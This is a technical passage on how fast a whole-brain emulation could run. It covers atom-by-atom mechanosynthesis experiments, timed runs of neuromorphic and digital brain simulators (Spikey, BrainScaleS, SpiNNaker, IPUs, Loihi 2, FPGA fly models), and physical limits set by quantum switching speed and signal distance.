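Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon to silicon. They work in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin and place a carbon pair as follows.

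1. The researchers heat a silicon chip to about 1,200 °C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the tip. They coat the terrace with hydrogen to make it unreactive.
2. They scan the tip over the molecules until one gives a clear image, a sign that it is standing upright.
3. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the tip, one on either side of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms. This exposes two silicon atoms with a spare bond each.
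4. Away from this site, a higher voltage strips the iodine cap from the molecule and leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
5. The researchers line up the molecule with the two silicon atoms, turn the voltage down to zero, bring the two surfaces together and draw them apart. They take a new image, and if nothing has changed they try again 0.05 nanometres deeper.
6. At some depth the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the carbon pair breaks away from the germanium, tilts over the trough and bonds to the other silicon atom.
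7. The researchers move the tip over a fresh molecule, check the result and begin the next placement.

Step 6 is a reconstruction from quantum-mechanical simulations, because the microscope records only what was there before and after. The process counts as mechanosynthesis because the motion in step 5 supplies the energy for the reaction, with no current flowing. An older technique triggers reactions with electricity.

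### What the researchers added and removed

Barrera and colleagues began by removing hydrogen. Their molecule took a single hydrogen atom from the silicon in 27 of 28 attempts, but seven of those were the wrong atom. In the one failure, the molecule apparently broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

Cowie and colleagues then placed carbon pairs in patterns, the largest an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also put a pair on top of one already in place, which produced a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Repeating this on a neighbouring pair gave two such chains side by side. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

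A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reports tests of the same molecule on silicon without the hydrogen coating. The molecule left its carbon pair behind only about half the time, and in many of the other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new molecule removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind.

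| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | hydrogen-coated | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (20 on target) |
| Remove a second hydrogen nearby | hydrogen-coated | 4.4 K | 24 of 24 (21 on target) |
| Place a carbon pair | hydrogen-coated | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place another pair beside it | hydrogen-coated | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | hydrogen-coated | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
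| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | hydrogen-coated | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair | bare | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned molecule | bare | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned molecule | bare | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These rates are good for reactions between single molecules, but they slightly overstate the method's reliability. The figures for carbon on hydrogen-coated silicon count only attempts that started from a correctly prepared site, so they exclude preparation errors. Even with correctly prepared sites, the chance of completing all four carbon steps in a row is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. A true failure rate of 3 or 4% could also still produce 100 successes in 100 attempts.

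With the redesigned molecule, Blue and colleagues removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L shape. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the next image and removed it with another molecule.

### How far to trust the results

All three teams work for CBN Nano Technologies, which wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents on parts of the method. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, whose designs and calculations appear in the previous section, co-authored all three papers and helped conceive the work. According to a biography of one of the company's principal scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a conference announcement, the firm grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The bank-note company and the Canadian government paid for the research. The papers appeared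 as preprints. Blue and colleagues treat their underlying data as company property, but academics may request them.

No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the open questions. Cowie and colleagues cite two related experiments by other groups. In 2003, researchers moved selected single atoms vertically using only mechanical contact, and in 2023, researchers transferred single gold atoms with a reactive carbon group fixed to a surface. These results make the new claims more plausible, but neither experiment involved building with carbon.

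The microscope does not identify elements directly, so the researchers infer that they have placed carbon from the shape of the new feature, its match with simulated images, and the change in the molecule's own images after it loses its carbon pair. The case is strong for single pairs, partly because breaking down acetylene gas on silicon produces the same feature. The four-carbon chain is less certain because its simulated image contains a detail that the real one lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute this difference to limited resolution.

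### Which objections survive

The experiments contradict Smalley's claim in its most general form. Without water or enzymes, a molecule held a reactive carbon pair, carried it to a chosen site and released it. Changing both one atom in the molecule's cage and the length of its legs changed which reaction took place. *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that "fat" and "sticky" fingers are design problems in these limited systems, which seems right if other laboratories can reproduce the results.

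Crowding may still be a serious problem. The lowest yield on hydrogen-coated silicon, 84%, came when the researchers built a second four-carbon chain right beside the first. Cowie and colleagues propose two explanations for a recurring failure at this step. One is that the molecule bonded to the finished chain instead of to its target, which is close to the problem Smalley described. Inside diamond, every carbon atom is bonded to four others 0.15 nanometres away, so a builder would have to work in much tighter spaces than these.

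Calculation is also a less reliable guide than Drexler's approach requires. When the surfaces separate, either the carbon–germanium or the carbon–silicon bond must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts respectively, a difference of about 1% that slightly favours the carbon staying attached to the molecule. In practice, the molecule left the carbon behind more than 90% of the time. Planning thousands of different placements on a computer would require better predictions, or tools with a much larger difference between the two bond strengths.

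The experiments barely address Jones's objections. At 4 kelvin, parts jitter only about a ninth as much as they do at room temperature, and nobody has made a diamondoid part whose surface could be checked for rearrangement. Drexler's defenders point out that a factory could run cold and still make machines for use at room temperature, but those machines would have to survive the warming. Of the four unknowns on the National Academies' list, the experiments provide some data on two, by demonstrating a handful of reactions and giving some first error rates. They do not measure energy efficiency, and the main text of Cowie and colleagues' paper does not give the time per operation.

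### From 18 atoms to a processor

The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, so a solid gate of about 2,800 is roughly 150 times larger. Merkle and Freitas's link-and-joint lock, with 120,695 atoms, is about 6,700 times larger. Drexler's benchmark processor would weigh about 10^-16 kilograms, and a carbon atom weighs 2 × 10^-26 kilograms:

10^-16 kg ÷ (2 × 10^-26 kg) = 5 × 10^9 atoms

That is nearly 300 million times as many as in the X. Counting atoms also understates the gap, because the X consists of nine separate pairs lying flat on silicon. The longest continuous piece of carbon has four atoms, and none of the carbon is diamond.

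A gate built two atoms at a time would take 1,400 placements. If each succeeded 93% of the time and nobody could fix mistakes, the chance of a perfect gate would be

0.93^1,400 ≈ 10^-44

An even chance of success would require no more than about one error in 2,000 placements. A processor takes 2.5 billion placements, so an even chance of making a perfect one would require no more than about one error in 3.6 billion. A manufacturer could accept looser standards by testing gates and discarding bad ones, or by designing circuits that tolerate some faults.

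Correcting errors as they happen would help far more. If the builder could detect and undo every mistake before the next step, a success rate of 93% would add only about 8% to the number of attempts. The microscope is already used to inspect each placement, so mistakes can be detected. Undoing them is harder, because a wrongly bonded carbon atom in the middle of a growing solid would soon have others on top of it, whereas the stray silicon atom that Blue and colleagues removed was exposed on the surface.

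Speed is the larger obstacle. In Barrera and colleagues' illustrated example, removing one hydrogen atom took four approaches, with images to check for a change. A single STM image commonly takes from several seconds to several minutes. If a complete placement took one minute, which is optimistic, a gate would take 23 hours and a processor about 4,750 years. The hypothetical emulation that runs at the speed of a living brain needed 100 million processors, or 5 × 10^17 atoms. To finish them in a year, a factory would have to make 8 billion placements a second. At one placement a minute per tool, it would need nearly half a trillion tools working at once.

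Drexler expected numbers of this kind and planned for molecular machines to build more molecular machines until there were enough. They would also work much faster than a laboratory microscope, since a small, stiff arm can move back and forth far more often than a large one. But each of CBN's molecules delivers one carbon pair, and the microscope then has to find another molecule. A factory would need tools that reload themselves, and mechanosynthesis to make the first of those tools.

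## Neuron circuits and brain simulations that have been built and timed

Engineers have been running silicon neurons thousands of times faster than living ones for well over a decade. They use accelerated neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons physically. A voltage on the chip rises and falls as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane would, but faster. Digital simulators instead calculate each neuron's voltage step by step. So far, the physical circuits have been much faster than the digital simulations but also much smaller.

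### Why small circuits run fast

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and lets some of it leak away. Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues (2013), in *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*, give the equation that the neurons on a Heidelberg chip called Spikey obey:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) − Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C its capacitance, g the conductance of the leak and E the resting voltage. Each term in the sum is a synapse, whose conductance gᵢ rises briefly when a spike arrives and pulls the voltage towards Eᵢ. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. With no input, the sum is zero and the solution is

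V(t) = E + (V₀ − E)e^(−t/τ), where τ = C ÷ g

The time constant τ is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Halving the capacitance halves τ, and so does doubling the conductance. In the cell that Spikey imitates, the capacitance is 0.2 nanofarads, so a leak of 20 nanosiemens gives a τ of 10 milliseconds. A circuit with a capacitance of 1 picofarad and a leak of 1 microsiemens would have a τ of 1 microsecond, so it would trace the same curve 10,000 times faster.

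For a whole network to run at k = 10,000, every other duration in it has to shrink by the same factor, including how long a synapse's effect lasts and how long a neuron rests after firing. If one of these stayed slow, the network would behave differently instead of just running faster.

### Ten thousand times faster: Spikey and BrainScaleS

The Spikey chip was five millimetres square and had 384 neurons, though a technical fault limited experiments to 192 of them. Each neuron could receive up to 256 inputs, and each synapse had one of 16 strengths. Jeltsch and colleagues ran six different networks on the chip, all at about 10,000 times biological speed. The link to the host computer was too slow to supply input spikes during a run, so they loaded the spikes into memory beside the chip beforehand and played them back.

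Its successor, BrainScaleS, used whole silicon wafers. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues, 2017) describes a wafer with 196,608 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses, again designed to run at k = 10,000. The team trained a far smaller network on it, with 135 neurons and 3,700 synapses. This network sorted small images of handwritten digits into five classes. Each image appeared for 0.9 seconds of the network's time, or 90 microseconds of real time.

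The wafer also holds fewer neurons when each has a realistic number of inputs. A single circuit has only 220 synapses, so engineers join up to 64 circuits to make one neuron with up to 14,080 synapses. A model of cortex described below has 3,880 synapses per neuron. Each of those neurons would take 18 circuits, so the wafer would hold about 11,000 of them.

Physical circuits are also imprecise because no two transistors are exactly alike. Even after calibration, the wafer's time constants varied by about 10% from neuron to neuron. Schmitt and colleagues compensated by training the network on the hardware itself. They repeatedly ran it, recorded its spikes and calculated corrections in software. After a few tens of rounds, it was nearly as accurate as the software version. This method works when there is a correct answer to train towards. An emulation of a particular person's brain would have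 to match the original's parameters, so errors of 10% might be harder to correct.

### BrainScaleS-2 and the bee

The next Heidelberg design, BrainScaleS-2, runs at k = 1,000. It is ten times slower than its predecessor, but its chip includes a digital processor that can change the synapses while the network runs. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, used a prototype with 32 neurons to play a simplified version of Pong. The processor simulated the game and strengthened or weakened synapses according to how well the network had aimed the paddle. Random variation in the circuits helped because it made the network try different moves. An ordinary processor running the same network in software was at least ten times slower and used over 1,000 times as much energy.

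In a later experiment on the prototype, the network controlled a body. After wandering in search of food, a bee can fly straight home because its brain keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has flown. Researchers had traced this ability to a circuit in the brain of a sweat bee, *Megalopta genalis*. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024) describes a reduced version of this circuit built from 18 silicon neurons.

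1. Four compass signals, one for each of north, east, south and west, indicate which way the bee's head is pointing. Two more indicate how fast the scenery is moving past each eye.
2. Eight neurons add up how far the bee has gone in each direction. A silicon neuron forgets its inputs too quickly to do this alone, so the chip stores the totals as synapse strengths.
3. Eight more neurons compare the direction of home with the bee's present heading.
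4. Two motor neurons, left and right, turn the bee by firing at different rates.

A flight lasted 200 milliseconds in real time, or 200 seconds in the bee's simulated time. The bee flew randomly for the first 50 milliseconds, and then the network steered it.

No real bee or robot could make such a flight in a fifth of a second. If the network had controlled a body that moved at ordinary speed, the result of each turn would have taken a thousand times too long to reach it. Schreiber and colleagues therefore simulated the bee's body, eyes and surroundings on the chip's processor, also at k = 1,000. The processor sometimes had to send the neurons a spike every 10 microseconds, which is 1,000 ticks of its 100-megahertz clock. One full update of the body took longer than that, so the researchers split the update into three parts and sent spikes in between. There was time to simulate only a simple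 world, in which the bee was a point moving across an empty plane, updated ten times per bee-second.

In 1,000 flights, the bee always set off home in the right direction. It ended up circling a spot that missed home by an average of 4.9% of the typical outward distance. The researchers then evolved the synapse strengths, testing 15 sets in each of 320 generations, and reduced the error to 1.0%. These 4,800 flights would have taken more than 11 days in real time. The whole experiment took 32 minutes, which is about 500 times faster, and the flights themselves took only 16 of those minutes.

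Schreiber and colleagues note that the chip's speed does not depend on the size of the network, because every neuron has its own circuit. But a bigger network needs more chips. The full-size BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses. A standard model of one square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 of these chips, as Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*.

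The connections between those chips would be the hard part. At k = 1,000, the model's neurons would together fire about 250 million times a second. Each neuron's 3,880 synapses would be spread across most of the chips, so every chip would have to receive around 200 million spikes a second.

### Superconductors, light and moving ions

Some physical effects are much faster than a transistor circuit charging a capacitor. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. A small current crosses it without any voltage. Above a critical current, the junction produces a voltage pulse, and the area under that pulse is always the same:

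h ÷ 2e ≈ 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds

Here h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. A pulse half a millivolt high therefore lasts about 4 picoseconds, which is about 250 million times shorter than an average nerve spike. Like a neuron, the junction produces a standard pulse once it crosses a threshold. To imitate a neuron more closely, circuits join two junctions in a loop, where one starts the pulse and the other ends it.

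A Josephson junction with a critical current of a tenth of a milliamp releases about 2 × 10^-19 joules per pulse, roughly 70 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. But the usual niobium circuits work at about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin, and real ones need several times more.

Lasers can also fire like neurons. In one design, the laser contains a material that absorbs light until enough energy has built up, then suddenly becomes transparent. The laser emits a short pulse and has to recover before it can emit another, which can take a nanosecond or less. Such neurons are hard to connect because light beams pass through one another without interacting. To add up its inputs, a network usually has to convert the light into an electrical signal and back, which takes time and energy.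 Optoelectronic designs do this with superconducting detectors that pick up faint flashes, electronic circuits that add them up, and a light source that sends the result to many other neurons at once. The detectors typically need tens of nanoseconds to recover, so these neurons would fire more slowly than bare junctions, but still thousands of times faster than living neurons.

Ionic synapses speed up learning rather than firing. A voltage pushes ions, such as protons, into or out of a thin channel, which changes how well the channel conducts. The ions stay in place when the voltage stops, so the synapse keeps its new strength. Ions are heavy and normally move slowly, but a strong electric field can move them very quickly across a layer a few nanometres thick.

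Researchers are still finding uses for these devices. Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing* lists a 2025 paper by Boikov and colleagues about using spiking nanolasers for neural sampling, a way of calculating probabilities from random firing. The picosecond and nanosecond figures here are for single events in single devices, and a network's speed also depends on its connections. All the timed runs of the cortical model that Schöfmann and colleagues list used digital electronics.

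### A square millimetre of cortex, against the clock

That cortical model is the standard test for brain simulators. The neuroscientists Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann built it from a dozen empirical studies, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, arranged in four layers, each with neurons that excite others and neurons that inhibit them. They are all point neurons, meaning that each has a single voltage for the whole cell and no branches. Most simulators advance the model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

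In 2018 the model ran at a twentieth of biological speed on SpiNNaker, a Manchester machine with many small, slow processors and a special network for passing spikes between them. A conventional supercomputer ran it at about a third of biological speed, and a graphics processor later reached about half. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues then brought SpiNNaker up to biological speed (k = 1) in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019).

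Rhodes and colleagues distinguish two meanings of real time. A simulator may keep up only on average, finishing ten seconds of activity in ten seconds but falling behind during bursts. True real time means finishing every step before the next is due. In one stretch of steady activity, the cortical model produced about 25 spikes per step, but at its peaks 55 excitatory and 38 inhibitory neurons fired in a single step. In the earlier version, each processor updated its neurons and handled all their incoming spikes, and some received over 300 messages per step from the simulated background input alone. Rhodes and colleagues divided these jobs among separate groups of processors. The new version finished every step on time and ran for 12 hours at a time.

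| Year | Hardware | k |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, reorganised | 1 |
| 2021 | IBM INC-3000, a machine made of many FPGAs | 4 |
| 2022 | Conventional processors | 1.9 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 |

An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose logic circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Graphcore's IPUs are processors made for machine learning. Schöfmann and colleagues hold the record with a run on four IPUs, which simulates a day of the model's activity in about an hour. They say researchers would like to reach k = 100. The record has improved by only about 11% since 2023, but the IPU version is much easier to reprogram than the FPGA one.

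These timings leave out some of the work. The record run did not copy spikes off the chips during the timed period, and its synapses had fixed strengths, so the model could not learn. The Pong network on BrainScaleS-2 did learn at k = 1,000, but it had only 32 neurons.

### Waiting for memory and messages

Each IPU has 1,472 processor cores running at 1.85 gigahertz. The cortical model is spread over the four chips, with about 13 neurons per core. At k = 22.7, a core has about 8,000 clock ticks for each 0.1-millisecond step. Updating 13 simple neurons takes only a small part of that time, and the rest is spent on the spikes.

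1. Each core updates its neurons and notes which ones have fired.
2. Groups of cores gather the numbers of the neurons that fired into short lists.
3. The chips send those lists to the cores that hold the corresponding synapses.
4. Each receiving core looks up the synapses in its memory and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons, at whichever future step the delay requires.

Updating the neurons takes the least time of the four, and delivering the spikes takes the most. Delivering a spike to one synapse means fetching about seven bytes (the synapse's strength, its delay and the target's number) and doing one addition. Each spike requires 3,880 of these deliveries, which are scattered across memory because the model's wiring is random. A conventional processor often waits around a hundred nanoseconds for data from separate memory chips. Each core in an IPU has its own small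 memory, which it can read in six clock ticks, or about three nanoseconds. Schöfmann and colleagues attribute much of their simulation's speed to this local memory.

The other delay comes from cores waiting for one another. Some signals in the model take only 0.1 milliseconds to arrive, so a spike fired in one step may affect a neuron in the next. The cores must therefore exchange spikes after every step, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread, one of six streams of work on each core, delivers spikes to 2.7 synapses per step on average, but the busiest of the 35,328 threads delivers to about 18. Using eight IPUs instead of four reduced the speed-up from 22.7 to at most 15.6, because messages had further to travel and there was too little calculation to divide among the extra cores.

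A simulator does far less work if it processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. The hypothetical emulation in the first section updated every synapse once a millisecond, which for the cortical model would take 3 × 10^11 updates per second of activity. The model's neurons fire only about three times a second on average, so this approach needs about 10^9 spike deliveries, some 300 times fewer. The required computation, C in the formula k = R ÷ C, therefore depends on how active the brain is.

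### Two flies

The cortical model represents a generic patch of tissue, not one from a particular animal. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) notes this limitation when comparing it with models of whole nervous systems. A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, now exists for the fruit fly. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of an adult fly's brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips, which are digital but handle spikes in dedicated circuits. The model has about 140,000 point neurons. Its 50 million synapses reduce to 15 million connections when all the synapses between the same two neurons are counted as one.

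The simulation's speed depended on what the fly was doing. In one test, about 20 sugar-sensing neurons received input and only 0.3% of the brain became active. Simulating one second of this activity took 54 milliseconds, so k was 18.6. Wang and colleagues then made all the neurons fire at random at a chosen rate.

| Activity | Clock time per simulated second | k |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of sugar, about 0.1 spikes per neuron per second | 0.054 s | 18.6 |
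| 0.5 spikes per second | 0.189 s | 5.3 |
| 5 spikes per second | 0.948 s | 1.05 |
| 40 spikes per second | 5.79 s | 0.17 |

Wang and colleagues raised k in the sugar test to about 80 by using steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, but they had to round the 1.8-millisecond signal delay up to 2 milliseconds. A brain running on such a machine would speed up when it was less active and slow down when it was more active, so its subjective time would pass unevenly relative to clock time unless the designers held it to a fixed pace.

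*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran a larger model on a single inexpensive FPGA. The model covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. When handwritten digits were presented through the model's visual neurons, each 100 milliseconds of activity took 86.8 milliseconds to simulate on average, for a k of 1.15, and none of 2,000 runs took more than 100. Completely white images produced more spikes and took 108 milliseconds. Even on ordinary images, the system does not meet Rhodes and colleagues' stricter definition of real time, because about 8% of individual steps overran in a detailed check.

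The chip's clock runs at 80 megahertz, 80,000 times the highest firing rate of a neuron, but the simulated fly gains only 15% in speed. Memory was the main constraint on the design. The neurons' voltages and other changing values took up 6.8 million bits, and the chip had room for 6.3 million. Storing them off the chip would have required a connection nearly seven times faster than the one available, so Ye compressed them to 24 bits per neuron. He also delayed looking up a spike's destinations until the spike was due to arrive, so that a neuron with 11,200 connections put one entry in the queue instead of 11,200. Together with related changes, this cut memory traffic by more than half.

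On a chip this small, arithmetic still limits speed. The chip updates 42 neurons at a time, so updating them all once takes nearly 4,000 of the 8,000 clock ticks available for each step at real-time speed. Even if no neuron fired, the simulated fly could run at only about twice its natural speed.

Compressing the values barely changed the simulated fly's overall firing rates, but only 42% of individual spikes matched those of an uncompressed version, because small rounding differences grow as the network runs. Schöfmann and colleagues likewise checked their cortical model by its statistics rather than spike by spike. The mismatch may not matter much, since living neurons are noisy too, but the fast simulations reproduce a brain's general pattern of activity more faithfully than its exact sequence of spikes.

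### A mouse's cortex, in detail

All the models described so far treat each neuron as a point. Real neurons have long branches, and signals arriving on different branches can interact before they reach the cell body. A more detailed model divides each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and solves the membrane equation for every compartment. Because this takes much more computation, modellers sometimes combine detailed neurons with point neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of mouse visual cortex in which 179,000 point neurons surround about 52,000 detailed ones.

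In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a newer simulator, reports that the simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, a k of 0.03, according to Liarokapis's blog summary of the work, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). A news summary also gives 32 seconds as the upper limit.

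Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second (GeekWire, 2025). *CerebroSim* estimates that the mouse cortex simulation ran at 7.3 quadrillion, or about 2% of that capacity. Even in this simulation, with far more calculation per neuron, the processors seem to have spent most of their time on something other than arithmetic, though the estimate does not show how much of that time they spent waiting for memory. Other teams have run simplified models on the scale of the human brain.

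### Scale against speed

| System | Neurons | Biological detail | k | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikey | up to 192 | point neurons as physical circuits | 10,000 | 2013 |
| BrainScaleS wafer, digit recognition | 135 | point neurons as physical circuits | 10,000 | 2017 |
| BrainScaleS-2, bee navigation | 18 | point neurons as physical circuits, simplified bee circuit | 1,000 | 2024 |
| SpiNNaker, cortical model | 77,169 | point neurons, random wiring | 1 | 2019 |
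| Four IPUs, cortical model | 77,169 | point neurons, random wiring | 22.7 | 2026 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, fly brain | about 140,000 | point neurons, mapped wiring | 0.17–18.6, with 0.1 ms steps | 2025 |
| One FPGA, fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | point neurons, mapped wiring | 1.15 | 2026 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | about 9 million | branching neurons | about 0.03 | 2025 |

The largest system, the mouse cortex simulation, has nearly 50,000 times as many neurons as Spikey and runs about 300,000 times more slowly. Multiplying a system's number of neurons by k gives the neuron-seconds of activity it produces per clock second. Spikey at full size produced about 1.9 million and the IPUs about 1.75 million, although Spikey was one small chip and its neurons had far fewer inputs than those simulated on the IPUs. The mouse cortex simulation ran on one of the world's largest computers but produced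 only about 280,000, because each of its neurons takes much more computation.

The trade-off between size and speed has a different cause in each kind of machine. A digital simulator slows down as the network grows because its processors must update more neurons and wait for more messages. Physical neuron circuits need not slow down, but engineers must build every neuron and synapse and connect them with links that are fast enough, and nobody has yet done that for a network the size of the cortical model. None of these systems has run a network as large as a fly's brain at even 100 times its natural speed.

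## How fast a whole artificial brain could run: limits of switching, distance and heat

The speeds of the machines in the previous section depend on how they were built, and none is near a physical limit. Ordinary matter could in principle switch about a trillion times faster than a neuron. A whole artificial brain could not speed up that much, because signals would still take time to cross it and its heat would still have to escape.

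### The fastest possible switch

Quantum mechanics ties speed to energy. To switch, a part has to pass from one state to another that a perfect measurement could always tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time t of at least

t = h ÷ 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the part's average energy above the lowest it can have.

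The proof is short. A quantum state combines components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. If pₙ is the share of the component with energy Eₙ, the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πi Eₙt ÷ h)

The overlap starts at 1, and the two states are fully distinct when it reaches 0. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives

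real part of S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part of S

When S is 0, both of its parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Physicists already had a similar bound that used the spread of the energies instead of their average. That bound seemed to allow very fast switching for very little energy, because a state can have a small average energy and an enormous spread. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds. Only states whose spread equals their average energy E can reach the combined limit. These states, such as an equal combination of zero energy and 2E, only flip back and forth. Running through a long series of different states takes twice as long per step, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10^33 steps a second.

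The strength of chemical bonds limits how fast parts made of molecules can switch. Stepping through 10^15 states a second requires an average energy of 3.3 × 10^-19 joules, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 5.8 × 10^-19 joules. At around 2 × 10^15 steps a second, each switching part would hold enough energy to break the bonds that keep it in shape. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, also derives a limit of about 10^15 operations per bit per second for ordinary matter, from the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. This rate is a trillion times the highest firing rate of a neuron and 10,000 times the switching rate of a present-day logic gate.

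Frank's (2003) slides on the engineering of very small computers give a lower ceiling of 12.5 trillion operations a second at room temperature. This assumes that each bit holds only as much energy as the surrounding heat would give it, about 4 × 10^-21 joules. Designers can supply more energy, so the ceiling applies to parts that run on very little energy, not to every possible switch.

Lloyd also calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second if all its energy (mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules) went into computing. To use that energy, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Even with one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit on speed by a factor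 of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second. The highest estimate for emulating a human brain is 10^30 operations a second, so other limits will apply long before the quantum mechanical one.

### Distance

Nothing travels faster than light, so parts that must exchange a signal within a time t can be at most ct apart, where c is the speed of light. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. But in an emulation at k = 1,000,000, a subjective millisecond lasts only a nanosecond of clock time, in which light covers 30 centimetres.

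Comparing the machine with the brain gives a more useful bound. A signal crosses the brain in a time equal to the brain's length divided by the speed of its axons. The emulation has to carry the same signal across the machine in 1/k of that time:

machine length ÷ machine signal speed ≤ (brain length ÷ axon speed) ÷ k

Rearranging this gives

k ≤ (machine signal speed ÷ axon speed) × (brain length ÷ machine length)

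The table takes an axon speed of 100 metres per second and a brain length of 10 centimetres.

| Signal | Speed | Highest k, machine 10 cm across | Highest k, machine 1 cm across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in diamond | 10,000 m/s | 100 | 1,000 |
| Electrical signals in wires | 100,000,000 m/s | 1 million | 10 million |
| Light in a vacuum | 300,000,000 m/s | 3 million | 30 million |

These limits are approximate. They would all be about three times higher using the 30 metres per second estimated for the longest cortical fibres. Sound also travels along a stiff diamond rod at nearer 17,000 metres per second than the rounded 10,000. The bound applies separately to each connection, so most of the brain's long fibres, which are slow, would leave time to spare. A designer could also place parts that need fast communication closer together.

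Signal delay severely limits rod logic. The 10^14 benchmark processors needed for a millionfold speed-up would fill about 6 cubic centimetres, a cube 1.8 centimetres on a side. If they communicated by pushing rods, signals could cross that cube only fast enough for a k of about 550. A smaller machine has shorter signal paths but fewer processors. The highest k that satisfies both requirements is about 3,500, with 350 billion processors in a solid cube 2.8 millimetres on a side. Leaving room for cooling would lower that limit, and exceeding it would require electrical or optical connections between processors.

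Lloyd measures how parallel a computer is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one operation takes. A spike lasts about a millisecond and needs one to three milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, so the ratio for a brain is between one and three. In a machine of the same size with 10-picosecond gates, a signal takes about a nanosecond to cross, or 100 gate times. The gates are 100 million times faster than spikes, but the machine as a whole could run only a million times faster than a brain, because most of the time would go to moving signals across it. Lloyd found that a one-kilogram computer of ordinary density at the quantum limit would have a ratio of about 10^10. Compressing it would lower the ratio, but only a black hole would reach a ratio of about one.

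### Heat

An emulation's power consumption is

P = k × N × e

N is the number of operations needed to emulate one second of brain activity, and e is the energy each one takes.

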